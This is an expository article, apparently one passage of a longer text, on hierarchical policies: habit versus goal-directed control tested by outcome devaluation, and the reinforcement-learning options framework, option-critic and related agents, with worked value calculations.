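# Hierarchical policies: general goals pursued through cue-specific skills

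## What habits and goal-directed actions are, and how they are tested

A hierarchical policy organises behaviour on two levels. The upper level pursues an outcome, such as a meal or a finished piece of work, by selecting among learned routines that lead to it. At the lower level, particular cues trigger each routine, which then runs step by step without any check on whether the outcome is still worth having. Psychologists proposed this arrangement to explain how planning and habit fit together in rats and people, and AI researchers have a formal version called the options framework. An agent built this way would look habitual or purposeful depending on when it was tested. The tests for these two kinds of behaviour come from the psychology of animal learning.

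### Policies, rewards and two kinds of value

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a rat in a test chamber, a person at a keyboard, or a program playing a game. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action based on what it observes. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe the agent's learning problem in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with learning from reward. The problem consists of states, which are the situations the agent can be in; the actions available in each state; transitions, by which an action leads from one state to another; and utilities, which are the immediate worth of each state as reward or punishment. Utility depends on the agent's condition. Water, for example, is worth more to a thirsty animal. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes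 that action and continues from there.

One way to know a value is to remember how well the action has paid. A cached value is a stored estimate of this kind, and only new experience of taking the action changes it. In the simplest case the agent corrects the estimate after each attempt:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward received − old estimate)

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and the difference in brackets is the prediction error. In a task with several steps, the reward term also includes the agent's estimate for the state it reaches next, so the agent can learn before the task ends. Researchers call this model-free learning because it requires no model of where each action leads.

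A planned value is an estimate that the agent computes at the time of choice, from expected consequences and their present worth:

planned value = sum over possible outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the action × present worth of the outcome)

In model-based control, the agent searches a branching tree of future states and actions. In a long task, the search soon needs an unrealistic amount of memory and processing as the tree deepens. Looking up a cached value takes almost no computation, but the value can be out of date.

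Suppose a rat has learned that each lever press brings a food pellet worth 1, so its cached and planned values for pressing are both 1. Away from the lever, an experimenter then pairs the pellets with illness, making each pellet worth −1. At the next choice, the planned value drops to −1, but the cached value stays at 1 because the rat has not pressed the lever since the pairing. If the rat then keeps pressing and getting pellets, with a learning rate of 0.1, its cached value falls to 0.8 after the first press and below zero after the seventh.

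### Two tests of a goal-directed action

Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, define an action as goal-directed if it is sensitive both to whether it still causes its outcome and to what that outcome is worth. That is, the agent acts because it believes the action will produce something it currently wants. A habit, in the same tradition, is a response that a stimulus triggers directly. It was established by past reward and does not depend on what the response now brings.

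Outcome devaluation tests whether an agent's actions depend on the current value of their outcome. After training, experimenters make an outcome less desirable and see whether the agent still works for it. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a typical version, in which an animal learns to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then eats one of the foods freely until it has had enough. If its actions are goal-directed, it then performs less of the action that earned that food. The other common way to devalue a food is to pair it with illness.

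An animal fed before a test may work less simply because it is full. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* controlled for this by feeding each mouse for 45 minutes before two separate tests, once with the flavour of liquid food that its lever had earned and once with a different flavour. The mice ate similar amounts both times, but those with limited training pressed less after eating the flavour they had worked for than after eating the other, so general fullness cannot explain the difference.

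Contingency degradation leaves the outcome as attractive as ever and breaks its link with the action. The experimenter starts giving the animal pellets whether or not it presses. A standard measure of the link is

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

and free pellets push it towards zero. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, went further and reversed the link. During training a key press earned coins with probability 0.6 and waiting earned nothing, which gives a ΔP of 0.6. In the test, pressing still paid with probability 0.6 but waiting paid with probability 0.9, for a ΔP of −0.3. In the first of three experiments, 50 people had 24 two-minute training blocks with one cue and only 6 with another. Their response rates fell from about 0.9 per second to below 0.4 for both cues. Extra training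 made no detectable difference there or in the two experiments that followed.

Experimenters normally run the devaluation test in extinction, meaning that the lever is present but no longer delivers anything. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains that delivering the outcome would allow new learning during the test. The rat in the worked example would stop pressing after only seven bad pellets, so a habitual rat would soon be hard to tell from a planning one. Consistent with this, Balleine and Dezfouli report that when pressing delivers the devalued food, rats with extensive training stop about as quickly as rats with modest training.

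During extinction, the cached value of pressing falls because pressing no longer produces food, but it falls at the same rate whether or not that food has been devalued. The informative measure is therefore the difference between responding for the devalued food and responding for one that has kept its value. If the animal responds less for the devalued food, it must have combined its existing knowledge of which action produces which food with its knowledge of what the food is now worth.

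Contingency degradation offers less protection, because the agent has to experience the new arrangement to learn that the link has gone. An agent with only cached values could eventually pass the version Molinero and colleagues used, because its estimate for waiting would climb towards 0.9 and overtake its estimate of 0.6 for pressing. The speed at which responding changes is therefore part of the evidence.

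### "Habit" as a failed test

Both tests give positive evidence of goal-directed action but only negative evidence of habit. If animals respond less for a devalued food than for a control food, the experimenter concludes that they were pursuing the food. If the two rates do not differ detectably, the experimenter usually concludes that the behaviour was a habit. Balleine and Dezfouli object that this treats a null result as a finding. An animal that is confused, has forgotten which action earns what, or has trouble connecting its beliefs about outcomes with its desire for them will produce the same result, so an apparent habit may be impaired goal-directed control. The criterion also fails to separate habits from some other reflexes, such as Pavlovian conditioned reflexes, which are also insensitive to whether an action causes its outcome.

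The test also has statistical problems. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues note in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that animal studies are often too small to detect a real difference reliably, and that the result can depend on how many minutes of the test the experimenter analyses. Responding declines during extinction, and the gap between devalued and valued responding tends to shrink with it, so analysing a longer period makes a finding of "no difference" more likely.

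Goal-directed behavior can also look like habit if devaluation has not fully worked. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) had 107 students press keys for pictures of diamonds and gold bars, both of which stood for money. About half trained for one day and the rest for three. A message then announced that one of the two outcomes would now reduce their earnings, and the students were tested in extinction. Cluster analysis separated 71 students who clearly adjusted to the change from 36 who adjusted much less. Those 36 would usually be classed as habitual, but they also rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant than the other 71 did. This suggests that the devaluation had not fully worked for some of them, who may have kept pressing because they still wanted the outcome.

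Students who trained for longer were also less likely to appear habitual. The apparently habitual group included 24 of the 55 students who trained for one day and 12 of the 52 who trained for three. The theory that repetition builds habits predicts the opposite. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues then reanalysed two earlier datasets in which people had worked for snacks, and again found less change in behaviour where the devaluation had been weaker. The correlations are modest (0.32 in their own data, 0.20 and 0.28 in the older sets), and the team had not preregistered these comparisons. Failed devaluation probably accounts for some, but not all, of the apparent habits in such experiments.

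Repetition has proved a poor way to produce habits in human laboratory studies. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts, which is another reason to want a positive test for habits.

Balleine and Dezfouli propose that a habitual action is quick, takes nearly the same physical form each time, belongs to a chunk (a sequence of actions stored and selected as one unit), and is insensitive to its consequences and their value. The chunk criterion assumes their theory of habits, so someone who thinks a single response can be a habit has no reason to accept it.

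Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, looked for direct evidence of control by a stimulus. They trained rats with two signals, each indicating that a different response would earn food, and the food was the same for both. After devaluation the rats kept responding and still matched each response to its own signal, whereas confused rats would have mixed the responses up.

Even a genuine failure on the devaluation test does not show which mechanism produced the behavior. An agent can fail because it relies on cached values, or because stimuli trigger its responses directly, without any stored value. Many researchers treat model-free learning as the theory of habit, but Watson and colleagues describe a rival proposal in which cached and planned values both belong to goal-directed control and habits come from repetition alone. An agent may also fail because it considered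 the outcome's value earlier, when it committed to a whole sequence of actions.

### A plan that starts a routine

Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, illustrate this third possibility with a person choosing between restaurants on the near and far sides of a road. The goal-directed system evaluates both and picks the one across the road. That choice triggers a road-crossing habit, in which the person heads to the crossing point, looks left, and crosses, in a fixed order. Control then returns to the goal-directed system, which chooses from the menu.

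The crossing routine is a skill, a learned lower-level routine that particular cues trigger and guide and that runs for several steps. In this account it runs open-loop, without using feedback along the way. A closed-loop routine would respond to each new observation. The upper-level policy chose the crossing routine, and reaching the pavement outside the restaurant is a choice point, a moment when one skill has ended and the upper level selects the next. If the same person looks for a good dinner in many different streets and towns, this account calls the pursuit of that one outcome across situations a drive.

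Dezfouli and Balleine contrast this with a flat architecture, in which habits are single actions. At every step, an arbitrator selects either the planner or the habit system to control the next move. It does so at the start, at the crossing point, and before looking left. Both designs produce a mixture of planned and habitual behaviour, but they differ in where the habitual actions should occur.

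Everyday mistakes give the two-level picture some plausibility. Watson and colleagues describe someone who plans to stop at the dry cleaner's on the way to work, gets into the familiar car, and arrives at work with the laundry still on the back seat. The plan started the driving routine, which then ran to its usual end. But an anecdote like this cannot rule out the flat design, because an arbitrator that handed control to habit at the turn for the dry cleaner's would produce the same mistake.

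Tests of such an agent are either local or global. A local probe tests single actions while a skill is running. In the restaurant example, the experimenter would wait until the person had set off, tell them that the restaurant across the road had been making customers ill, and watch whether they still looked left and crossed. A global probe tests which skills or end results the agent selects, at choice points or over whole episodes. The experimenter would tell the person the news before they chose a restaurant, then record where they ate. On a strict reading of the two-level account, the person fails the local probe by crossing anyway but passes the global one by eating elsewhere. Real pedestrians may well stop halfway, and experiments are needed to find out how far a skill continues after such news.

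To show that one agent has both levels, the evidence for each must come from that agent and concern the same outcome. A mixed result across a group is not enough. Watson and colleagues cite a study in which the group average looked goal-directed, but only about a third of the participants responded less for a devalued food, while two thirds responded about equally for both foods.

The local failure is also a null result, so it is weak evidence on its own. Passing a global probe after the same devaluation shows that the agent registered the change, remembers what leads to the outcome and no longer wants it. Forgetting and failed devaluation are then poor explanations for the failure inside the skill. The experiment must still show that failures cluster inside skills and successes at choice points, a pattern that the flat architecture gives no reason to expect.

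## How the options framework builds a policy in two levels

To check whether failures cluster inside skills, an experimenter has to know when a skill starts, what governs it while it runs, and when it ends. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) defined all three precisely for reinforcement learning. They looked for the smallest extension of the standard theory that would let an agent choose among courses of action of any length, from twitching a muscle to travelling to a distant city. They called these options.

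The standard theory treats the learning problem of states, actions and rewards as a Markov decision process, or MDP. In each time step a primitive action a, the smallest unit of choice, takes the agent from state s to state s′ and brings a reward r. "Markov" means that the chances of each next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The agent tries to maximise its return, a sum of future rewards in which later rewards count for less:

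return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

### The parts of an option

An option is a triple (I, π, β):

- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- π, the option's own policy, gives the probability of each primitive action in each state while the option runs.
- β, the termination condition, gives the probability that the option stops on arrival in each state.

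For an option that opens a door, the initiation set I contains the states in which a door is present, the policy π reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the termination probability β equals 1 once the door is open.

When the agent starts this option in state s, it draws an action from π for that state, and the environment moves it to s′. The option then stops with probability β(s′). Otherwise, the agent draws its next action from π for s′, and so on until the option stops. A primitive action also counts as an option that always lasts one step, so an agent can choose directly between "turn left" and "go to the station". Some options need memory, for instance to stop after a fixed time. Sutton and colleagues therefore allow semi-Markov options, whose π and β may depend on everything that has happened since the option began, but not on anything earlier.

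The upper-level policy, μ, is a policy over options. In state s, the agent selects option o with probability μ(s, o) from the options that can start there. It follows o until o terminates, then reaches the next choice point of the two-level account and uses μ again.

Sutton and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a grid divided into four rooms connected by hallway cells. The agent can move up, down, left or right. A move works as intended with probability 2/3, and otherwise the agent goes in one of the other three directions. Each room has two hallways and one option for reaching each of them, so there are eight options in all. An option can start anywhere in its room or in the room's other hallway. Its π follows a shortest path to the target hallway, and its β is 0 inside the room and 1 everywhere outside it.

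### The value of an action that takes time

The value Q(s, o) is the return the agent can expect if it starts option o in state s, follows it to the end, and then goes on choosing options by μ. Because the option lasts a variable number of steps, k, the equation has to discount what follows by that duration:

Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(sₖ)]

V(s) = sum over options o of μ(s, o) × Q(s, o)

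The symbol E stands for the average over everything that may happen, since both k and the final state sₖ are uncertain. To plan with this equation, the agent needs a model of each option. The model has two parts: r(s, o), the discounted reward the agent can expect to collect on the way, and p(s, o, s′), the probability of ending in s′ with each case discounted by how long it takes. The equation then becomes

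Q(s, o) = r(s, o) + sum over s′ of p(s, o, s′) × V(s′)

This is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state or choice in terms of the values of the states that follow. It has the same form as the equation for single actions. Sutton and colleagues show that an MDP with a fixed set of options is a semi-Markov decision process, in which actions take varying amounts of time. Mathematicians had already developed planning and learning methods for such processes.

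For example, suppose γ = 0.9, the agent never slips, and rewards come only at the goal. One hallway is 3 steps away and has a value of 0.5, and the other is 6 steps away and has a value of 0.8. The option for the near hallway is worth 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 0.36, and the option for the far one is worth 0.9⁶ × 0.8, or about 0.43, so the agent should choose the far hallway.

In the four rooms, options made planning much faster. Sutton and colleagues placed a goal in one hallway and computed values in repeated sweeps over the grid. With primitive actions, accurate values spread from the goal by one cell per sweep. With hallway options, every cell in the adjoining rooms had an accurate value after one sweep, and every cell in the grid had one after two. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, hallway options alone could not solve the task, because they end only at hallways. Combining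 hallway options with primitive actions gave nearly correct values everywhere by the fourth sweep. Primitive actions alone would by then have reached only the cells within three steps of the goal.

Options reduce the computation and experience an agent needs, but they do not raise the best return it can achieve. An agent that picks the right primitive action at every step does at least as well as any agent that picks among options. This becomes important when the agent has to learn its options during training.

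### What behaviour can reveal about levels

Any policy over options also determines which primitive action the agent takes at each moment. Sutton and colleagues call this single-level description the flat policy. Even if μ and every option depend only on the current state, the flat policy usually depends on history. Their example is an agent with one option for picking up an object and another for putting it down. The two options may require different movements from the same arm position, so predicting the next movement requires knowing which option is running, and that depends on what happened earlier.

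It is tempting to turn this into a test: find a state in which the agent acts differently depending on how it got there, and conclude that it has options. But this would only show that the agent has memory. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, write out the probability of passing from one pair of state and running option to the next:

P(s′, o′ | s, o) = sum over a of π(a | s, o) × P(s′ | s, a) × [(1 − β(s′, o)) × same(o, o′) + β(s′, o) × μ(s′, o′)]

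The term same(o, o′) is 1 if the option has not changed and 0 if it has. The formula does not require o to be a skill. It could be a number in a memory cell that a single-level rule reads and rewrites at each step.

The number itself is dispensable. Let h be the full record of what the agent has observed and done so far. The probability of its next action is

P(a | h) = sum over o of P(o | h) × π(a | s, o)

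The result depends only on the action and the record. A network that computed it directly from the record would have no options, termination condition or separate μ, but it would produce every course of behaviour with the same probability as the two-level agent. If the record includes information about an outcome's current value, the network could also reproduce the two-level agent's pattern of passes and failures after devaluation.

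Behaviour alone therefore cannot prove that an agent has separate levels, but it can rule out a single-level policy without memory and make two levels the simpler explanation. A two-level agent that checks outcomes only at choice points must fail to respond to changed outcomes during a skill and respond to them between skills. A single-level policy with memory could produce this pattern or almost any other, so the pattern is weaker evidence for it. Telling the two apart for certain requires examining or intervening on the agent's internal workings.

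### Where the drive and the reflex sit

In this formalism, a drive would be encoded in μ and the values that guide it. If the goal in the four rooms moves from one hallway to another, an agent that recomputes Q(s, o) will combine the same eight options in a different order. It pursues one outcome from many starting points and by many routes without changing any of the options.

The reflex would be in the option's policy, π. For a hallway option, this policy maps the agent's current cell to a movement. It doesn't depend on what the goal is worth, so the agent walks to the hallway the same way whether the goal is worth 1 or 0.

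Having μ on top does not guarantee that the upper level is goal-directed, however. Sutton and colleagues describe planning with option models, but they also describe a learning rule that updates a cached value each time an option ends:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γᵏ × max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

Here r is the discounted reward the agent collected during the option, and the maximum is taken over the options available next. An agent that relied on this rule would still choose the route to spoiled food despite having two levels, so it would fail both the local and the global probe. An agent needs planned values at the upper level to pass a global probe.

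Planning with options can also go wrong after devaluation if the outcome arrives in the middle of an option. The model's reward term r(s, o) sums the rewards collected during the option without recording what they were. If a rat eats the pellet before the option ends, r(s, o) still includes the pellet's old value. To correct this, the planner would need a separate prediction of which food the option brings. If the food comes after the option ends, its value enters through V(s′), which the planner can correct by recomputing.

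### Leaving an option early

So far the agent has had to finish every option it starts. Sutton and colleagues relax this requirement by letting the agent interrupt an option. At each step the agent compares Q(s, o), the value of continuing with the current option, with V(s), the value of choosing again in the current state. If choosing again is worth more, it stops the option.

They prove that this never lowers the expected return from any state, and that it raises the expected return wherever there is some chance of an interruption. The agent behaves exactly as before until the interruption, then switches to a continuation with a higher expected return. The same reasoning applies to every later interruption.

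In one demonstration, an agent crosses a flat space in small steps, using options that each lead straight to one of seven landmarks. The best route from landmark to landmark takes 600 steps. With interruption, the agent turns towards the next landmark before reaching the current one and takes 474 steps. The best route in primitive actions takes 425. In a second demonstration, an agent moves a mass from rest at one point to rest at another, with one option that stops it halfway and one that takes it to the end. Finishing both options takes over 200 steps because the mass has to almost stop in the middle. With interruption, it takes 121.

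Interruption changes the result we should expect from a local probe. Suppose an agent learns, halfway through a skill, that the outcome has become worthless. If it recomputes its values and allows interruption, it can abandon the skill at the next step, even though π has no information about the outcome. The skill will continue regardless only if π ignores the outcome's worth and the termination rule ignores the upper level's values. The two-level account of habit therefore assumes both a hierarchy and an agent that does not check, or cannot check quickly enough, whether to go on.

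An agent might not check because checking can require new planning. Sutton and colleagues point out that comparing values already computed takes very little computation. After a devaluation, though, the stored values are out of date, and the agent has to plan again before the comparison is useful. Skills save effort because the agent does not plan at every step. An agent could instead reconsider at every step and never commit to an option for longer than that. Its options would still speed up the computation of values, but its behaviour would show no sign of skills that run to completion.

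### Learning from fragments and from subgoals

The cached-value rule above learns once per completed option. Sutton and colleagues also developed intra-option learning, which uses every step. If an option depends only on the present state, each state along its course is as good as a fresh start. Every other option that would have taken the same action can learn from that step too. The update is

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γU(s′, o) − Q(s, o)]

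U(s′, o) = (1 − β(s′)) × Q(s′, o) + β(s′) × max Q(s′, o′)

U is the value of arriving in s′ with option o still running, where o may either continue or stop and let the agent choose the best option available. In the four rooms, an agent that took only random primitive actions learned the values of hallway options it had never selected. Sutton and colleagues prove that, for options with deterministic policies, the estimates converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

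This complicates a devaluation test, because the cached value of a whole skill can change even if the agent never performs the skill from start to finish. To keep that value unchanged before the test, an experimenter must also keep the agent away from at least the parts of the route from which it could reach the devalued outcome.

The agent can learn an option's policy π from a subgoal. The designer assigns a bonus g(s) to each state in which the option may end, and the agent learns to maximise the reward along the way plus this final bonus. For a hallway option, the target hallway might have a bonus of 1 and all other cells outside the room a bonus of 0. Sutton and colleagues trained all eight hallway options this way while the agent wandered at random in a world with no goal and no rewards, and the learned values came close to the ideal ones.

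Such a skill is directed at the hallway, since an agent that slips off its path corrects its course. It is reflexive only in relation to the final outcome, whose value played no part in the training. Sutton and colleagues took the subgoals as given and left open where an agent would get them.

### Closed-loop options and open-loop chunks

An ordinary option is closed-loop, because π responds to each new state. Dezfouli and Balleine (2012), in *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning*, argue that habits are open-loop chunks, in which each action follows from the one before. The options framework can describe such a chunk as a semi-Markov option whose next action depends only on how many actions it has already performed. In the four rooms, where each move works with probability 2/3, a four-move chunk would go entirely as intended in only about 20% of attempts, whereas a hallway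 option would steer back after each slip.

Dezfouli and Balleine propose that chunks form when they save enough time to make up for such errors. Suppose the agent usually follows action a with action a′. If it always performs a′ without looking, it sometimes loses reward, because another action would have been better in the state that came up. The expected loss is

loss = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [V(s′) − Q(s′, a′)]

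Running the actions together saves τ time steps of looking and deliberating. If the agent earns an average reward of R̄ per time step, the time saved is worth R̄ × τ, and the chunk forms when the expected loss is smaller than that. Suppose action a is equally likely to lead to either of two states. In one, a′ is the best choice. In the other, a′ yields one drop of juice where a different action would have yielded two, so the expected loss is half a drop. At an average reward of 0.1 drops per time step, the chunk forms only if it saves more than five time steps.

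While a chunk runs, the agent does not evaluate its individual actions, so it cannot notice when one has become a mistake. Dezfouli and Balleine conclude that chunks should form only after long experience, once the agent can be sure of its estimates. They cite an experiment in which Matsumoto and colleagues trained monkeys to push three lit buttons in a fixed order and then changed the position of the third. On the first trial, and sometimes the second, the monkeys still pushed the old third button although a different one was lit.

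Dezfouli and Balleine's case against cached values as the basis of habit comes from a rat experiment with eight animals in each of four groups. Moderately trained rats had earned 120 deliveries of sucrose by pressing a lever, and extensively trained rats had earned 360. The extensively trained rats did not press less when they were full of sucrose, which cached values can explain. Dezfouli and Balleine then delivered sucrose every ten seconds without any need to press, and made each press delay the next delivery. The moderately trained rats cut down their pressing compared with controls, but the extensively trained rats did not. If cached values had controlled their pressing, the extensively trained rats should have cut down too, because they experienced the delays directly.

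The argument is suggestive, but the groups were small, and the finding for the extensively trained rats is a null result. A cached-value system that learns very slowly after long training might also produce both results. Dezfouli and Balleine reply that slow learning cannot explain the devaluation result, because the animals get no feedback in extinction. They are right about slow learning alone, but stored values already explain that result, and the two could work together. Dezfouli and Balleine accept that some variant of model-free learning might explain both findings.

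An experimenter can distinguish open-loop chunks from closed-loop skills by changing the surroundings and the outcome independently. Moving a button mid-sequence tests whether the agent uses feedback about its situation, and spoiling the juice tests whether it uses the outcome's current value. An open-loop chunk should respond to neither change. A closed-loop skill that runs without interruption should adjust to the moved button but not to the spoiled juice. Adjusting to the surroundings is therefore poor evidence that an agent is still taking the outcome's value into account.

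### Whether training creates options and keeps them

Sutton and colleagues designed the hallway options by hand or gave the agent the subgoals for them. Bacon and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn its options from the task reward alone. Their method, option-critic, requires the designer to specify only the number of options. The agent adjusts each option's policy and termination condition in small steps toward higher expected return, while also learning the policy over options.

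Agents first learned to reach a goal in the east doorway of the four rooms. After 1,000 episodes, the goal moved to a random place in the lower right room. Averaged over 350 runs, the agent with options recovered faster than two agents that learned only primitive actions. Its options were most likely to end near the doorways, although it was given no information that doorways were useful. In Atari video games, agents with eight learned options outscored DQN, a well-known network that learns cached values for primitive actions, in three of four games.

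But the options did not last without help. For the termination condition, the learning rule depends on the difference

advantage = Q(s, o) − V(s)

The rule lowers the probability of stopping when the current option is worth more than a fresh choice, which makes the option last longer, and raises that probability when the option is worth less. This gradual version of interruption is still in use. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies it to networks that divide their work among specialised parts.

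The rule is biased towards shorter options. If the upper level always picks the best option, V(s) equals the highest Q(s, o) available, so the advantage is never above zero. The rule can then shorten options but never lengthen them. Bacon and colleagues did find that options tended to shrink over training. They countered this by adding 0.01 to the advantage, so that any option close to the best one would continue, and in some experiments they also penalised the agent for switching options. The underlying reason, according to *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017), is that options trained only for return tend to disappear because primitive actions can already solve any MDP.

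Options can degenerate in two ways. If every option lasts one step, the upper level makes every decision and the skills are just primitive actions. If one option learns the whole task and never stops, the upper level makes only one choice. Neither collapse lowers the agent's return, so training on task reward doesn't discourage either one. The agent would then behave like a flat agent even though its program still has two levels.

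One remedy is Harb and colleagues' deliberation cost, a margin by which another option must beat the current one before the agent switches. It plays much the same part as the time saved in Dezfouli and Balleine's theory, giving the agent a reason to continue a skill rather than reconsider it. The size of the margin is a matter of judgement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, describes work by Harutyunyan and colleagues on the conflict between the efficiency of long options and the flexibility of short ones. They let the agent act with one termination rule while it learned about another, and found benefits in learning short options from the experience of long ones.

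### Why hierarchy helped in practice

If primitive actions are enough, it is puzzling that two-level agents had succeeded at tasks where flat agents failed. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) looked for the cause in four tasks where a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze or push blocks. Two-level agents did well on these tasks, while ordinary flat agents made almost no progress. The upper level chose a new option or a new target position every ten steps. Because the designers fixed this interval, the options could not become shorter as they did in option-critic.

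Nachum and colleagues then trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside a two-level one. The shadow agent took 30% of its training data from the two-level agent's experience and 70% from its own. With rewards summed over several steps, it came close to the two-level agent on all four tasks, with a slight drop in the plain maze. The hierarchy thus helped mainly with exploration, because an agent that commits to a direction for several steps reaches places it would not reach by choosing a new direction at every step.

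They confirmed this with two exploration methods that have no upper-level policy. In one, the agent switched at random between a policy for earning reward and a policy for reaching arbitrary positions. In the other, it switched at random among five policies for earning reward. Each method matched the two-level agent on three of the four tasks. Using a separate network for each policy did help consistently, so dividing the work was useful even without an upper-level policy to direct it.

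A designer can train an agent with a hierarchy and end up with behaviour that a flat policy reproduces. Success on a task that seems to require skills is therefore weak evidence that the trained agent has any. Nachum and colleagues tested only a few designs, with fixed intervals, on single tasks. They did not test whether skills help an agent transfer what it has learned to new tasks, where one would expect reusable skills to matter most.

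### Skills with goals of their own

More recently, *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of reuse with AgentOWL, an agent that learns a growing collection of options. Each option consists of a policy and a goal, such as touching a particular ladder, and ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. Options can call previously learned options, so there can be many levels. The agent also learns a model that leaves out the details of movement and predicts only which goals will hold when an option ends. A language model suggests which known goals the agent might reach first on the way to a new one.

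Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested AgentOWL on *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall* and *Private Eye*, three Atari games known for being hard to explore. They counted an option as mastered once it reached its goal in at least half of its last 100 attempts. Agents without a hierarchy learned more options at first, but AgentOWL eventually mastered more. The other agents soon levelled off because they never stumbled on the long sequences of actions that the harder goals required.

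The clearest evidence of reuse comes from *Private Eye*. After training the agent from the game's usual starting point, the researchers moved it to a new one and gave it one extra option, for getting back to the usual start. With no further training, the agent reached each of three goals in all of 100 episodes. Without the extra option, its success rates were 2%, 1% and 26%, and a flat agent that took the goal as an input never succeeded. If the agent combines skills at the upper level, one would expect a single added skill to restore its ability to reach all three goals.

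Another experiment shows why these options survive training. The researchers kept the agent's model of the game, reset all its option policies to random, and trained the agent only to touch a key in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Options for places on the way to the key improved greatly, while options for places off the route remained poor. Whenever the agent calls an option, that option learns from whether it reached its own goal. The goal also fixes where the option ends, so there is no termination rule for training to degrade, as there was in option-critic.

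The drawback is that the hierarchy comes from the designers. Piriyakulkij and colleagues chose the goals, manually ordered them by difficulty, and gave the agent a list of objects instead of the raw picture. AgentOWL shows that an agent can keep and recombine skills when its design protects them, but leaves open whether reward for an outcome would produce such skills in a network without that design.

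The agent's upper level plans for only part of training. Early in the training of each option, the agent picks its moves with a policy computed from its model of the game. Control gradually shifts to a network that learns cached values from play, and by the end the agent relies on that network alone. If a goal lost its value at that stage, the agent might keep choosing the skills that lead to it until it learned otherwise or planned again. The experiments varied where the agent started and which skills it had, but not the value of its goals.

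## Why one agent fails a local test and passes a global one

A hypothetical example shows how a change in an outcome's value should affect a two-level agent.

The agent stands at a junction between two corridors. Four actions take it down one corridor to food worth 10, and four take it down the other to water worth 8. The reward comes with the fourth action, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent has one skill for each corridor, in which the sight of each stretch triggers the next step. Its upper level knows which outcome each skill ends in and looks up what that outcome is worth now. The two skills are therefore worth

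Q(food skill) = 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29

Q(water skill) = 0.9³ × 8 = 5.83

The agent chooses by a softmax rule, which turns values into probabilities so that better options are more likely but not certain:

P(food) = exp(Q(food)) / [exp(Q(food)) + exp(Q(water))]

The general rule multiplies each value by a number called the inverse temperature. A higher number makes the agent pick the highest-valued option more often. Here the inverse temperature is 1, and the agent picks the food skill 81% of the time.

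In the global probe, the experimenter makes the food worthless away from the corridors, then returns the agent to the junction. The food skill is now worth 0 and the agent chooses it only 0.3% of the time, so its behaviour looks goal-directed. In the local probe, the experimenter makes the food worthless just after the agent has taken its first step towards it. The same agent now looks habitual, taking the other three steps exactly as before, because nothing in the skill depends on what the food is worth.

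If the experimenter devalues the food before the agent enters the food corridor, the agent will enter it in about three trials in a thousand. That leaves almost no behaviour inside the skill for the local probe to measure.

### What an average conceals

Suppose the experimenter measures how much devaluing the food lowers the probability that the agent takes the next step towards it, at each of the four positions along the way. For the two-level agent, the drop is 81 percentage points at the junction and zero at the other three positions, an average of about 20 points. Someone who saw only the average could reasonably conclude that the agent plans weakly at every step.

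For comparison, consider a single-level planner. At each position it compares the whole remaining route to the food with the whole route to the water, including the walk back, and chooses by the same softmax rule. Devaluation lowers its probability of heading for the food by 81 to 98 percentage points, depending on the position, and by 93 on average.

There are two simple ways to dilute this planner with habit. In one, an arbitrator gives the planner control of a random 22% of steps and leaves the rest to cached values. In the other, the agent blends the two kinds of value before each choice, with a weight of 25% on the planned value and 75% on the cached one. Dezfouli and Balleine use a blend of this second kind to represent the flat architecture. All three agents have the same average drop:

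| Agent | Junction | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels, no interruption | 81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Planner controls 22% of steps | 18 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| Values blended, 25% planned | 40 | 25 | 10 | 3 | 20 |

The drops are in percentage points. Reporting them by position is enough to separate the first two agents. The blended agent is harder to rule out, because its failures also cluster inside the corridor even though it has no skills. As it gets closer to the food, the cached value of continuing rises and the water gets further away, so a small contribution from planning has less and less effect.

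The experimenter can remove this difference by giving the agent an equally good alternative inside the corridor. Suppose there is a side door two steps in, with water two actions beyond it. From there, the food is worth 9 before devaluation and the water 7.2. After devaluation, the blended agent's probability of continuing towards the food falls from 86% to 39%, a larger drop than at the junction. The two-level agent still walks past the door, just as it did before devaluation.

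Counting every action in the food corridor hides the skills instead of the planning. The total falls from about 3.2 per trial to 0.01 because the agent hardly ever enters, so the agent looks goal-directed throughout.

Dezfouli and Balleine faced a similar problem in a task where people make two choices in a row to earn money. They simulated a flat architecture and a hierarchical one, and both produced the same mixture of planned and habitual behaviour in the first choice. Their predictions differed only for the second choice.

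### When the agent can turn back

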